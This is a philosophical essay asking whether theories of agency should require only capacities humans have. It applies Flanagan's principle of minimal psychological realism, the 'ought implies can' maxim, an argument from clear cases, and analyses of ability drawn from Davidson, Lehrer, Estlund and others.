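# Whether Theories of Agency Should Be Limited to Capacities Humans Are Known to Have

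## What did Flanagan's principle say, and what is a theory of agency?

In philosophy, an agent is a being that can act. A theory of agency is an account of what makes something an agent, what makes an event its action, or what it is to act well as an agent. Some theories require only that an agent have beliefs and desires that move its body, while others also require the capacity to make long-range plans, to step back from its own motives and judge them, or to govern itself by principles. The more a theory requires, the more likely it is that actual people fall short of it, and philosophers disagree about whether that would be a fault in the theory.

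Moral philosophers have had a similar argument. Some moral theories seem to require more calculation or impartiality than humans can manage, and critics have taken this as a reason to reject them. In 1991 the American philosopher Owen Flanagan turned this criticism into a general rule for moral theories. One could apply his rule to theories of agency, so that they too must not require powers that humans lack. Whether that is a good idea depends on what the rule was and on what theories of agency are for.

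### The principle of minimal psychological realism

Flanagan (1991), in *Varieties of moral personality*, argued that moral philosophers should pay more attention to psychology. According to a 1991 review of the book in *Choice*, he complained that philosophers of every school, whether Kantian, consequentialist or virtue ethicist, appeal to human nature to defend their theories but seldom look at what psychologists have learned about it. His remedy was the Principle of Minimal Psychological Realism. *The Complexities of Morality*, a review in First Things, quotes it in full. Under this principle, anyone who builds a moral theory or holds up a moral ideal should make sure that the character, decision-making and conduct it calls for "are possible, or are perceived to be possible, for creatures like us".

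The rule covers character, decision processing and behaviour, and a theory could pass on one and fail on another. Character means lasting traits and motives. Decision processing is how a person arrives at a choice, including what she has to notice, work out and weigh. Behaviour is what she then does. Suppose a theory tells people to give a tenth of their income to whichever charity does the most good. The behaviour, handing over the money, is easy enough. But if the theory also requires each donor to compare every effect of every possible gift, no one could carry out the decision procedure. If it requires her to give without caring any more for her own children than for strangers, the difficulty is with the character it demands.

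An ideal satisfies the principle if it is either "possible" or "perceived to be possible." The second condition depends on what people believe about themselves, so an ideal can pass even if nobody has settled whether it is feasible, as long as people can sincerely aim at it. This makes the rule considerably looser. Read literally, an ideal that no one could reach would pass because of a mistaken belief that it is possible, and the wording doesn't specify whose belief counts.

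The phrase "creatures like us" sets the standard by what a kind of creature can do. One man's incurable timidity is no objection to an ideal of courage, because other human beings are brave. But the phrase is vague, since "us" might mean members of the species or people brought up in a certain sort of society. In a later chapter, *Naturalizing Ethics*, Flanagan, Sarkissian and Wong emphasize the species. They write that even before culture has had its effect, humans want different things from shelter, play and friendship than beavers, dolphins or orangutans do. They acknowledge that culture then shapes how people meet those needs.

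The principle is minimal because it requires only that an ideal be reachable, even if nobody lives by it now and most people could reach it only with great effort. Flanagan began his book with a discussion of moral saints, among them Gandhi, Mother Teresa and Oskar Schindler, the industrialist who saved Jewish workers from the Nazis. Hardly anyone does what Schindler did, and most people would find the prospect terrifying. But since a human being has done it, it is possible for human beings, so an ideal of rescuing strangers at the risk of one's life satisfies the principle.

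Flanagan's own example of an ideal that fails was act utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences. As Stern (2004) summarises the reasoning in *Does 'Ought' Imply 'Can'?*, a person who tried to use the theory as a decision procedure would have to determine which of her options has the best consequences, which is psychologically impossible. Flanagan drew only a limited conclusion from this, since act utilitarianism may still be correct as a criterion of rightness, a standard that fixes which actions are right whether or not anyone can choose by consulting it. Similarly, in most chess positions there may be a best move even though no player can calculate it to the end of the game.

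The *First Things* reviewer thought the principle hardly worth defending. He asked whether any moral teacher has ever admitted that everyone saw his ideal as impossible. He added that Christianity seems to break the rule on purpose, since it tells believers to be perfect and also tells them that nobody is. The principle is more useful than he allows. As the utilitarian case suggests, people can defend a theory for a long time without noticing that it prescribes something no mind can do, and psychological evidence can reveal this. But the reviewer's question does expose a weakness in the "perceived" clause, which would admit nearly any ideal that has ever had sincere followers. It is harder to say whether "be perfect" fails the principle. The reviewer says people cannot be truly virtuous *on their own*, so the answer depends on whether divine help counts towards what is possible for us, which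 a naturalist like Flanagan would deny.

### The argument for it, and the stronger realism it leaves out

*Naturalizing Ethics*, by Flanagan and colleagues, gives the fullest answer to why facts about psychology should bear on what is right. It points out that every great moral philosopher has made claims about how minds work, and it lists some familiar ones: that whoever knows the good does it, that a person who really has one virtue has them all, that morality breaks down roughly as much as social constraints weaken, and that benevolence would flourish if goods were abundant. Such claims can be tested. If one proved false, the moral theory resting on it would be in doubt, and its author would presumably have wanted to know.

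This argument uses psychology to filter theories that philosophers have reached by other means, not to derive an "ought" from an "is". The three philosophers agree that no set of psychological facts would amount to a complete ethics. At one point the chapter goes further, claiming that morality cannot aim at behaviour that no human being has any propensity to seek. This limit is stricter than the 1991 one, because a creature may be able to do something it has no inclination to do.

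Flanagan wanted to avoid two kinds of ethics, one so idealistic that it gives no weight to human nature and one so realistic that it becomes parochial. A stronger, parochial realism would fit moral ideals to people as they now are, with the attachments and habits their society has given them. In a society that depended on slavery, abolition would have looked psychologically unrealistic to many people, and a rule that protected their habits from criticism would have been a bad rule. Minimal realism does not protect those habits, because people can change, and some did.

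In *Utilitarianism and Psychological Realism*, Rietti (2009) separates three complaints that philosophers make under the name of realism. She files Flanagan's principle under "ought implies can" and calls it minimalist. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argue instead from the harm that living by an impartial theory would do to a person's flourishing. Elizabeth Anscombe holds that an account of value has to be built on a conception of human nature, which therefore does much more than rule things out. Rietti concludes that the dispute over utilitarianism is mostly about how much normative weight the psychological facts should carry, and why. Psychologists cannot settle that by gathering more facts, and the same difficulty will come up for theories of agency.

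### "Ought" implies "can"

The maxim that "ought" implies "can" is older than Flanagan's principle, and philosophers usually credit it to Kant. In its everyday form, it means that a person has a duty to do something only if she is able to do it. Vranas (2007) presents the familiar dispute over the maxim as a conversation between a professor and a student who, three minutes before the deadline, has no paper to hand in. The student argues that he has no obligation to hand one in because he cannot. The professor replies that people could then escape any duty by making themselves unable to perform it.

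Flanagan's principle does not bear on that quarrel, because handing in papers is well within human powers. The principle also applies to theories and ideals, judged by what a kind of creature can do, whereas the everyday maxim applies to one person's duty at one time. The principle covers character and ways of deciding too, and its clause about perceived possibility has no counterpart in the maxim.

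The two are more alike when philosophers use the maxim to argue about what a moral theory may contain. Stern's main example is James Griffin, who holds that there are no moral norms beyond the limits of human capacities. Griffin applies this to criteria of rightness as well as to decision procedures, so he rejects the defense that Flanagan left open to the utilitarian.

Stern thinks the maxim cannot support this argument. Its best support is the thought that it is wrong to blame people for what they cannot control. But judging an agent differs from judging an act, and a person may be blameless for failing to do what would have been right. The thought therefore supports only the claim that *blame* implies "can". Griffin also argues that a standard nobody can meet would be pointless. Stern answers that it might still inspire people, as Iris Murdoch thought the idea of perfection does, and that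 even a pointless standard could be true. He also considers the objection that a right act must be a duty for somebody. He replies that this may be so, but that the duty could belong to a conceivable agent without our limitations.

Even Kant, on Stern's reading, used the maxim only in its weak sense: the moral law binds *us* because we can follow it, but our abilities don't determine what it requires. Stern's case against Griffin seems strong to me on independent grounds, though it leaves Flanagan's position largely intact, since a decision procedure is meant to be followed and fails if nobody can follow it.

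### The standard theory of action

Most recent work on agency starts from a view that goes back to Anscombe and Donald Davidson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls it the standard conception. This conception treats intentional action as the basic notion and ties it closely to acting for a reason. Unintentional actions count as actions because of their relation to intentional ones. For example, someone who turns on a light may alert a burglar without meaning to. Alerting the burglar is still her action, because she turned on the light intentionally.

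Davidson added a theory of what makes an action intentional, which has become the standard one. An event is an intentional action if the agent's mental states cause it in the right way and make sense of it from her point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates this with Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Larry might also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it, without that being why he went. Either pair of states would justify the trip, but Davidson argued that Larry's actual reason is the pair that caused him to go. Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes need another way to distinguish his actual reason from the other pair. Several have offered one, for instance in terms of what Larry would have done if Gus had stopped cutting hair.

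Later versions of the theory put an intention between the desire and the movement. A person can want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can clean them, yet not go for months. She goes once she intends to. Davidson himself came to accept that intentions do not reduce to beliefs and desires.

The theory's most stubborn problem is explaining what "in the right way" means. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. The climber knows that loosening his grip would do it, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement they would justify, yet he did not let go intentionally. Some philosophers reply that in real action the mental state keeps guiding the movement and adjusting it to circumstances, which the climber's panic does not do. Davidson doubted that anyone could fully specify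 the right kind of causation.

Other philosophers think this account of agency includes too little, and a limit on theories of agency would most affect the capacities they add.

- Harry Frankfurt adds that persons, unlike other agents, have desires about their own desires and can want to be moved by one motive and not by another.
- Michael Bratman adds plans and standing policies, which hold an agent's conduct together over time and settle which desires she will treat as reasons.
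- David Velleman adds a desire to act in accordance with reasons, which the agent cannot disown and which therefore plays the part of the agent herself.
- Christine Korsgaard, who works in the tradition of Kant and from the agent's own perspective, adds that in acting on principles a person makes herself into a single, unified agent.

### Three aims of a theory of agency

These philosophers are answering different questions. A philosopher with a theory of agency may be trying to say what agency is wherever it occurs. Or she may be trying to describe human agency, including whatever sets people apart from other animals, or to say what good agency is, the kind an agent displays when self-controlled, wholehearted or fully rational.

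Velleman argued that the standard theory leaves the agent out, because a person can always disown the desire that moves her, and that it therefore misses what he called "human action par excellence". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele answered that someone who acts on a motive she disowns is still acting, only in a defective way. The standard theory was meant as an account of intentional action, not of what is special about humans or excellent in them, so the objection mistakes its aim. Mele seems right about the standard theory, but his reply doesn't count against Velleman's own proposal as an account of agency at its best.

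The standard theory can look far too demanding when applied to simpler creatures. It explains agency by beliefs, desires and intentions, which most of its defenders take to be states that represent the world, and some organisms seem to act without any such states. Davidson held that only humans have the relevant attitudes, because he thought these attitudes require language. If he is right and the theory covers all agency, then only humans are agents. The theory's defenders can avoid this result by treating it as a theory of one important kind of agency, intentional agency, and allowing for more basic kinds.

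It is often unclear which aim a philosopher has. Frankfurt presented his account as one of persons, and readers still disagree about whether he meant to replace the standard theory or build on it. The aim affects what a missing capacity would show. If people turned out to be worse than Frankfurt supposed at forming desires about their desires, that would weaken his account as a description of human beings, but it might not weaken it as a picture of what they could become.

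## What does the principle claim when it is applied to agency?

Flanagan wrote his principle for moral theories, and no philosopher appears to have named a counterpart for theories of agency. But several philosophers reject accounts of agency by arguing that people lack the powers those accounts require. Any general rule for theories of agency therefore has to be reconstructed from arguments that seem to depend on one.

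### Arguments that rely on such a rule

Paul Katsafanas holds that ethics can rest on certain aims built into action. Leffler (2016), in *The Foundations of Agency*, replies that the view of an agent's control that Katsafanas relies on is most likely false, because it requires our values to do work that they are "too fickle to do". Leffler infers directly from a fact about human values that a theory of agency is false. That inference makes sense only if a theory of agency has to fit human psychology.

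Pitman (2011), in *Free agency and its place within psychology*, comes nearer to a general rule. He places human free agency between two images, an Agent Automaton and a "Hyperrational, Hyper-reflective Agent". He objects to defences of free agency that place "empirically and normatively unreasonable demands" on people's powers of reflection, reasoning and self-control. This objection combines two complaints, that the evidence counts against our being such agents and that being one may not be desirable. Only the complaint about evidence concerns human capacities, since a life of constant reflection might be a poor one even if everybody could manage it.

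In *Chimps as secret agents*, Arruda and Povinelli (2015) look for a conception of agency that takes into account the abilities chimpanzees "have been shown to possess", which is the wording closest to the known-capacity version. Their standard is evidence, as it is in that version. But they are describing how chimpanzees act, and they do not claim that every theory of agency must be limited to demonstrated abilities. Applying the same method to people would produce a description of human agency and leave open what agency might be in anything else.

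### Four versions of the constraint

| Version | The rule | What it would exclude | Why someone might accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-capacity | A theory of agency may require only capacities that we know humans have | A condition that agents have a causal power nobody can detect | Theories should not run ahead of the evidence |
| Possible-capacity | A theory of agency may require only capacities that humans could have | A condition that agents have unlimited memory | Humans are agents, so agency cannot require what is beyond them |
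| Norms only | Standards for acting well may require only what humans could do, but an account of what agency is may require anything | A rule of rationality that tells people to check each new belief against all their others | A standard meant to guide people is no use if they cannot follow it |
| Human agency only | A theory that claims to describe human agency may require only capacities that humans could have | An account on which people make a conscious calculation before every movement | A description of humans should be true of humans |

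The known-capacity version is stricter than the possible-capacity version, because any capacity we know humans have is one they could have. The norms-only and human-agency-only versions limit fewer theories. In the table, both are worded to allow any capacity humans could have, but either could be restricted to capacities we know they have.

The norms-only version is the closest to what Flanagan wrote and hardly extends it. The human-agency-only version is the easiest to accept, and some philosophers build its restriction into their theories from the start. *On Action and Integration*, a paper on John Hyman's minimalist approach to action, discusses a condition of this kind, under which a *human* being counts as the author of an action only if her motor and cognitive systems worked together to produce it. Evidence that human actions often lack such integration would count against this condition,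 but evidence about how an octopus controls its arms would not.

The known-capacity and possible-capacity versions are more ambitious and need an argument, because under them facts about one species would limit what anyone may say about agency in general.

### The argument from clear cases

The best argument for a general limit uses humans as examples:

1. Humans are agents.
2. According to theory T, nothing is an agent unless it has capacity C.
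3. No human has C.
4. Therefore T is false.

The argument is valid. If T were true, humans would have C, since they are agents, but they do not have it. Suppose a theory counted a being as an agent only if it could compare all the consequences of all its options. A woman who takes a book from a shelf and starts to read is plainly doing something, yet the theory would imply that neither she nor anyone else is an agent. Most people would reject the theory before they would deny that she took down the book.

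None of the premises contains an "ought", so the argument doesn't need the maxim that "ought" implies "can". It works like any argument by counterexample. If a theory of memory made perfect recall a condition of remembering, it would imply that nobody has ever remembered anything. That would be enough to refute the theory, whether or not it is fair to expect perfect recall.

The argument establishes only that agency cannot require a capacity that human agents in fact lack. This rule falls between the known-capacity and possible-capacity versions. A theory that requires something no human could have also requires something no human does have, so the argument applies to every theory that breaks the possible-capacity rule. It also applies to some theories that satisfy that rule. Suppose a lifetime of training, which nobody has yet received, would enable people to survey all their own motives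 at once. A theory that made this ability necessary for agency would require only something that humans could have, but it would imply that there has never been a human agent.

The argument from clear cases does not establish the known-capacity version, because a capacity may exist without anyone knowing about it. *Agent causation* defends the theory that agents themselves, and not only events inside them, cause their actions. Its final section answers critics who contend that we could never know whether this theory describes a significant portion of human activity. Under the known-capacity version, that objection would be enough to reject the theory, since a theory may not require a power that nobody can know humans have. To reject it using the argument from clear cases, the critics would need the premise that humans lack the power.

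Ignorance does limit how confident anyone should be in such a theory. Let A be the claim that humans are agents and H the claim that humans have C. Since T and A together imply H, the probabilities must satisfy

P(T) ≤ P(H) + P(not A).

Suppose a theory T says that a capacity C is necessary for agency. A philosopher who is 99% sure that humans are agents, but only 30% sure that they have C, can be at most 31% sure of T. The known-capacity version is therefore right that doubt about whether humans have a capacity is a reason to doubt any theory that makes it necessary for agency, but such doubt is no reason to forbid the theory.

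### What the argument leaves alone

Premise 2 applies only to the necessary conditions in a theory of agency. Suppose a theory says that anything able to make a plan for the next thousand years and carry it out is an agent. No human can do that, but this doesn't count against the theory, because the condition is only *sufficient* and humans could still be agents in some other way.

A theory may also treat agency as a matter of degree, so that a being with more foresight or self-control is more of an agent, and it can place imaginary beings far above the human range. It may also describe a perfectly rational agent, as long as it doesn't require perfection for agency. The argument applies to theories of degrees or ideals only if they set a minimum. If a theory says that an agent must come within a certain distance of the ideal, then coming that close is a necessary condition, and the theory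 fails if no human meets it.

### Are humans agents?

A defender of T could deny the first premise. Philosophers take a similar denial seriously in the debate about free will. A John Templeton Foundation survey of that debate (2020) discusses whether humans have the abilities that free will requires, and what the moral and legal systems would look like without the assumption that they do. If humans turned out to lack those abilities, a sceptic would call this a discovery about humans and keep the definition of free will. A defender of T could likewise say that psychologists had discovered that there are no human agents.

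Arguments from clear cases sometimes go wrong in this way. Everyone in a seventeenth-century village might have agreed that a certain widow was a witch. If they then learned that no one has magical powers, they should have concluded that there are no witches. It would have been absurd to conclude instead that witches do not need magic.

Unlike "witch," the word "agent" would still be useful if the supposed power turned out not to exist. Calling the widow a witch credited her with magic, and without magic the word had nothing to describe. But people distinguish between someone who reaches for a book and someone who jumps at a loud noise without any theory of what the difference is. They would still need that distinction if it turned out that nobody can survey all her own motives.

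One hypothesis about the origin of the concept of an agent would strengthen this reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, Sims (2019) argues that the mature concept takes its reference from a minimal mindreading mechanism, which disposes people to treat agents as something distinct. If he is right, "agent" refers to whatever that mechanism picks out, and human beings are the most obvious candidates. The mechanism is fallible, though. The encyclopedia cites 1944 work by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel on our tendency to explain even the interactions of animated objects by desires and intentions. A disposition that misleads people about moving shapes could in principle mislead them about one another, although it is hard to say what "agent" would refer to if it did.

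The premise is most secure when "agent" means a being that does things intentionally, and less secure when the word also implies autonomy or freedom. Philosophers dispute whether people are ever fully autonomous, or free in the sense that moral responsibility requires, so a philosopher who offers a theory of free agency can reasonably refuse to assume at the outset that humans have it. The argument therefore has less force against theories of free or autonomous agency than against theories of agency as such.

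A more moderate defender of T might say that humans are only partly agents. No tabletop is perfectly flat, yet people correctly call tables flat because they are flat enough for the purpose. If "agent" works like "flat", C might define perfect agency, and humans might count as agents because they come close to it.

This is coherent, but it gives up the claim that C is necessary for being an agent. Arruda and Povinelli point out a similar difficulty in what many philosophers say about animals. These philosophers hold that the capacity to act for reasons is the hallmark of intentional agency, but also that chimpanzees act intentionally in a "merely purposive" way that does not require that capacity. The two claims are inconsistent, and calling the action "merely purposive" does not reconcile them. Someone who calls humans partial agents has the same problem. Either C is a condition of agency,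 in which case humans are not agents of any grade, or agency requires less than C, and the theory should say what it does require. An account of that lesser requirement would be the real theory of agency, and the argument from clear cases would then apply to it.

### Does the theory really require the capacity?

Critics sometimes attribute to a theory a requirement that its defenders do not accept. Arruda and Povinelli attack what they call the highbrow view of intentional action, which holds that acting for a reason involves an explicit, second-order grasp of the reason as one's own. They give the example of John, who is baking a cake and needs flour from a high shelf. He sees that a broken fly swatter will not move the bag, chooses a cane with a hooked end, and knows throughout why he is doing it. Sally, at the other extreme, spills her coffee for no reason. A third case falls between these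 two. A driver finds herself outside her house and cannot reconstruct what she did to get there. She stopped for red lights and avoided pedestrians, so the drive was not a reflex, but she did not consider her reasons as John did. Arruda and Povinelli think much of what people do every day is like her drive.

The driver example changes the argument from clear cases slightly. It shows that she acted without using her capacity to consider her reasons, not that she lacks it, since she can consider them when she likes. Her acting without using it is a problem for any theory on which every action requires its use.

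It is less clear that the standard theory of action is such a theory. Arruda and Povinelli acknowledge that Davidson's original account does not require agents to see their reasons as their own. They add the requirement because they think the theory needs it to exclude deviant causes, such as the nervousness that loosens the climber's grip. A defender can leave the requirement out by excluding these causes another way, for instance by requiring the mental state to keep guiding the movement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders answer similar criticisms by pointing out that the theory does not require conscious deliberation. So the driver is a good counterexample to the highbrow view, but fewer people may hold that view than Arruda and Povinelli suppose.

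Decisions are a harder case for the standard theory. Making up one's mind seems as clear an example of doing something as any, but on this theory a person does something intentionally only if she has an intention that includes doing it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this suggests that someone who decides to accept a job must already have intended to decide to accept it, and by then she would seem to have decided. The same problem arises for thoughts in general, because a person would need to intend to think a particular thought before she thought it.

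One could accept the result and conclude, as Galen Strawson does, that thoughts are hardly ever actions. Mele shows that the theory does not have this consequence for decisions. On his account, the person already intends to settle whether to take the job. Making a decision fulfils that intention, so it is intentional under that description, and deciding *to accept* counts as her action because it derives from that intention. Mele keeps both the theory and the clear case, which is usually the best outcome if the rereading is not forced. An argument from clear cases must target the weakest requirement that a theory needs.

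### Do humans lack it?

The third premise is that no human being has the capacity, so a single person who has it would make the premise false. The premise is easy to establish for some capacities, such as unlimited memory, which a finite brain cannot have. For others, the evidence is that people rarely use the capacity, which does not show that they lack it. Arruda and Povinelli call it an open empirical question how often people act on considered reasons. Even if people did so only twice a day, they would have the capacity.

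The argument does not always need such a general premise, because one person who is clearly an agent and clearly lacks C would refute T just as well. But it is much easier to deny that one unusual person is an agent than to deny that the whole species is, so a critic who relies on such a case may make the third premise easier to defend and the first harder.

A defender of T can also run the argument in reverse. If humans are agents, and agents must have C, then humans have C, whatever psychologists may have said. Korsgaard reasons somewhat like this, and Leffler (2019) reconstructs her argument in *The Constitution of Constitutivism*. To perform a human action, a person must make herself into a cause in the world, and to do that she must be a unified whole. To be unified, she must act on universalized maxims, principles she will keep accepting in every situation they cover unless she finds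 a good reason to change them. She can act on such maxims only if Kant's categorical imperative is the principle that most deeply makes her who she is. Since people do act, the categorical imperative must be that principle in all of us.

A critic who finds this incredible as a description of people will conclude that one of the links is too strong. Logic does not favour either side, because both accept that the links and the facts of human action together imply the surprising claim about human beings. The dispute should turn on whether the chain of conditions or the evidence about people is better supported. That evidence must also be independent of the theory. A psychologist who assumed that nobody acts on universal principles could hardly use that assumption to refute Korsgaard.

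Leffler himself tests another of Korsgaard's premises, that whoever values anything must value herself, without appealing to human beings. He borrows Sharon Street's idea of a community of bee-like creatures who value one another but not themselves, and he finds such a community entirely conceivable. Philosophers often argue this way, and it can work. But a philosopher who doubts the example may reply that the creatures only seem conceivable, a reply that isn't available when the example is an actual human being.

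### From prescription to description

A remaining objection is that human limits have no bearing on a definition of agency, so Flanagan's principle should not be applied to it at all. The principle concerns what moral theories prescribe, and it is appealing partly because people cannot follow an instruction to do the impossible. A theory of what agency *is* does not instruct anyone. Geometers can define a perfect circle even though nobody can draw one, and physicists can define a perfect vacuum even though no pump can produce one.

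The objection is correct about Flanagan's rationale. The principle that "ought" implies "can" supports only the norms-only version of the constraint. The argument from clear cases, however, provides a different rationale, which suits descriptive theories and does not apply to the circle. Nobody starts studying geometry convinced that the chalk figure on the board is perfectly round, but nearly everyone starts studying agency convinced that people do things. A theory that contradicts that conviction needs to be supported by something more credible.

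Because the rationale has changed, the rule differs from Flanagan's in three ways. It drops his clause about ideals that people *perceive* to be possible, since a mistaken belief that humans have C doesn't make T true. It also rejects any proposed necessary condition of agency that no human has yet met, because such a condition is already false, whereas a moral ideal can be sound even if nobody has yet lived up to it. Finally, humans lose the special place that the phrase "creatures like us" gives them. They matter because they are the agents we are most certain about, and any other equally certain example would limit theories of agency just as much.

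Constitutivism, the view that some norms bind us because of what it is to act or to be an agent, is both descriptive and prescriptive. For Korsgaard, the categorical imperative is both a condition of human action and a moral norm. If it turned out to be beyond human powers, a defender might treat "agent" as a technical term and concede that humans are not agents in that sense. A philosopher who only wanted to define a class of beings could accept this, though they would no longer be talking about what everyone else calls agency. A constitutivist would lose much more, because the project, as Leffler describes it, is supposed to show why norms apply to *us* and have force for us.

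After such a retreat, humans would be "shmagents". *New Shmagency Worries* (Leffler 2019) defines these as beings that are like agents but lack the features that are supposed to explain the norms. Critics of constitutivism usually present shmagents as a hypothetical alternative and ask why a person should not choose to be one and so avoid the norms. The standard answer is that an agent's attempt to become a shmagent would be self-defeating. That answer would not help a constitutivist whose theory required something no human has, because by her own account we would always have been shmagents.

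## What counts as a capacity that humans could have?

The possible-capacity version of the rule lets a theory of agency require any capacity that humans could have, so its effect depends on what "could" means. People use "could" for what ordinary adults already do, for what someone might achieve after years of practice or with a computer, and sometimes for anything that involves no contradiction. Suppose a theory says that an agent must check its beliefs for contradictions. The table gives six readings of "could have", from the strictest to the loosest, and the kind of checking the theory could require under each.

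| Reading | What the theory may require | What it may not require |
|---|---|---|
| What most adults do | Noticing that two beliefs conflict when both are in mind | Regular checks of beliefs that nobody has questioned |
| What some rare people do | Following a very long argument without notes, as a few chess players follow several games blindfold | A feat of memory that nobody has yet performed |
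| What training could produce | The habits of checking that an ordinary person would have after years of practice | A skill that no course of practice leads to |
| What human biology allows | The best checking that any human brain could do, even if nobody knows how to bring it about | Remembering more than a brain can store |
| What humans could do with tools, institutions or enhancement | Checking thousands of statements with a computer or a team of assistants | A check too long for any machine that could exist |
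| What is logically possible | A complete check of any number of beliefs in an instant | Only what is contradictory, such as a complete list that leaves something out |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes modal analyses, a family of theories that fit this ordering. On these theories, a person is able to do something if and only if she does it in some possible situation that meets a further condition. The readings in the table differ in that condition. Asking what training could produce means imagining people with the same brains but a different education. If the question is what tools could add, their equipment changes as well.

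### Where the readings come apart

What most adults do is poor evidence of what they could do, because people don't do many things that would be easy for them. The political philosopher David Estlund (2011) makes this point about theories of justice in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*. If people will never meet a standard, the fault may lie with them rather than with the standard. A theory of agency limited to what most adults do would similarly treat their habits as the limits of their capacities.

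Rare people who have a capacity are better evidence that humans could have it. Estlund considers the claim that selfishness is essential to human beings, and replies that anyone who believed it would have to say that Mother Teresa was not human. But a single success may be luck. Estlund notes that it is possible to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck, though nobody has the ability to do it. Theories of agency need *intentional* ability, which Alfred Mele says requires some control over the result. He grants that someone who rolls a six was able to roll it, but only in a thinner sense.

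A capacity that only a few people have is also a bad necessary condition for agency. A theory that required agents to be as unselfish as Mother Teresa would satisfy the possible-capacity version on every reading but the strictest, because humans could be that unselfish. But it would also imply that almost nobody is an agent, so the argument from clear cases would refute it. The looser readings are more useful for ideals of agency.

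Counting what people could acquire through training would include capacities that nobody has now. Wiens (2015) says in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice* that some political philosophers appeal to "second-order" abilities, which people lack now but could acquire through a long series of steps. Estlund gives the example of Joseph Carens, a political theorist who imagined a market economy in which everyone works to earn as much as possible even though the state then equalizes all incomes. Carens conjectured that people could come to want to work this way if they had the right upbringing. Wiens objects that a person's lack of motivation may also keep her from taking the steps. Someone who could become generous through years of practice might be unable to make himself begin. The same could be true of reflection, since the people who reflect least on their motives may be the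 least likely to start.

Human biology probably allows capacities that no existing training produces. Nobody could read before the invention of writing, although people then presumably had brains much like ours. Reading also shows that there is no sharp line between biology and tools. A child who has learned to read has the skill herself, but she could not have acquired it without a script and a teacher.

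The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes between *narrow* and *wide* abilities. A person has her narrow abilities because of her internal constitution, so a physical duplicate of her would have them too, wherever it was. Her wide abilities also depend on her surroundings. A man who never misses an appointment because he writes them all in a diary has a wide ability to keep his appointments, but may have no narrow one. A theory of agency concerned with what people get done can count the diary toward his capacities, while a theory that requires agents to organize their lives by their own mental powers may have to exclude it.

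Institutions extend human powers further by dividing up work that no individual could finish, but they do not remove every limit. Estlund assumes that a society can meet a standard only if each of its members is able to do their part. If enhancement includes any change that a surgeon or an engineer might one day make to a person, then "what humans could have" covers whatever we could turn humans into, and the rule excludes very little. It excludes even less on the logical reading, under which a theory may require unlimited memory.

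The possible-capacity version therefore has distinct content only in the middle of the table, where possible capacities are roughly those that human biology allows, given some upbringing and training that people could actually go through. This is also the most natural reading of Flanagan's phrase "creatures like us".

### Abilities that people are not in a position to use

Philosophers distinguish between general and specific abilities. A concert pianist on a plane with no piano has the *general* ability to play but lacks the *specific* ability, which she would have only if everything she needed were in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet.

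Theories that require agents to be able to plan or reflect are best read as requiring a general ability, since people remain agents while they are asleep and unable to plan. Specific abilities matter more to accounts of particular actions, since nobody can intentionally play a sonata without an instrument at hand. They also matter to norms about what a person should do at a given time. A student who has no paper three minutes before the deadline has the general ability to write papers but cannot write one in time.

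General abilities also differ in how widely a person can use them. Simon Kittle calls an ability *global* if a person can exercise it in a wide range of circumstances and *local* if the range is narrow. A tennis player who can serve only in still air, on a good court and without distractions has a local ability. Many people may likewise have only a local ability to examine their own motives, which they can use when calm and rested but not when angry. Philosophers who make this ability a condition of agency seldom say how wide the range of circumstances must be. Nearly everyone may qualify if agents need the ability only in some favourable circumstances, but perhaps few do if they need it under pressure.

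The most influential account of what it is to have an ability, which goes back at least to David Hume, is the *conditional analysis*:

*S has the ability to A if and only if S would A if S tried to A.*

The analysis fits many cases. The pianist at her piano would play if she tried, while most other people would produce only noise. But Keith Lehrer published a standard counterexample in 1968. Somebody offers a man a bowl of sweets that includes small round red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would take it, since nothing is wrong with his arm. But he cannot choose to, so Lehrer says he is unable to touch one. The conditional is true of him even though he lacks the ability.

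Donald Davidson proposed replacing trying with having beliefs and desires that would make sense of the action. This does not help with Lehrer's case, because the man's aversion prevents him from having the desire.

In a second kind of counterexample, a person seems to have an ability but fails the conditional test. A good golfer tries to sink an easy putt and misses. She seems to have had the ability all along, but it is false that she would have sunk the putt if she had tried, because she did try. A defender of the analysis can answer that she lacked only the specific ability on that occasion. Romy Jaster deals with the golfer directly in a more recent account, on which having an ability depends on succeeding in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which one intends to. The man with the sugar balls remains the more serious problem, because the conditional test covers only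 what would happen if people tried, and some limits on human beings are limits on what they can get themselves to try.

### Being unable to bring oneself to do something

Estlund rejects the view that a theory of justice is false if human nature prevents people from ever complying with it. He accepts for the sake of argument that "ought" implies "can", but he counts a person as able to do something exactly when she would usually succeed if she were to "try and not give up". On this conditional account, he argues, such limits do not cancel moral requirements.

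Estlund's main example is a man called Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the side of the road. Bill wishes he had more willpower, but he is so selfish that he cannot bring himself to wrap the rubbish and take it to the kerb. He has no phobia or compulsion. He *can* take it there, since he would succeed if he tried and did not give up. Estlund thinks it would be silly for Bill to claim that his selfishness releases him from the requirement to do so.

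Estlund then imagines a queue forming behind Bill, first Nina, then Kim, and eventually every human being, all making the same plea. Each should get the answer that Bill got. If one man's selfishness does not cancel the requirement, it makes no difference that everyone is equally selfish, even by nature. Otherwise, Estlund argues, a natural human tendency to cruelty would make cruelty permissible.

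He sets phobias and addictions aside, so Lehrer's case does not count directly against his view. But he discusses someone whose fear of heights keeps him from crossing a glass bridge to save lives. The fear may reduce the blame this person deserves, but it does not remove the requirement to cross. It may not even excuse him if, for instance, he could bring himself to cross only for people of his own race.

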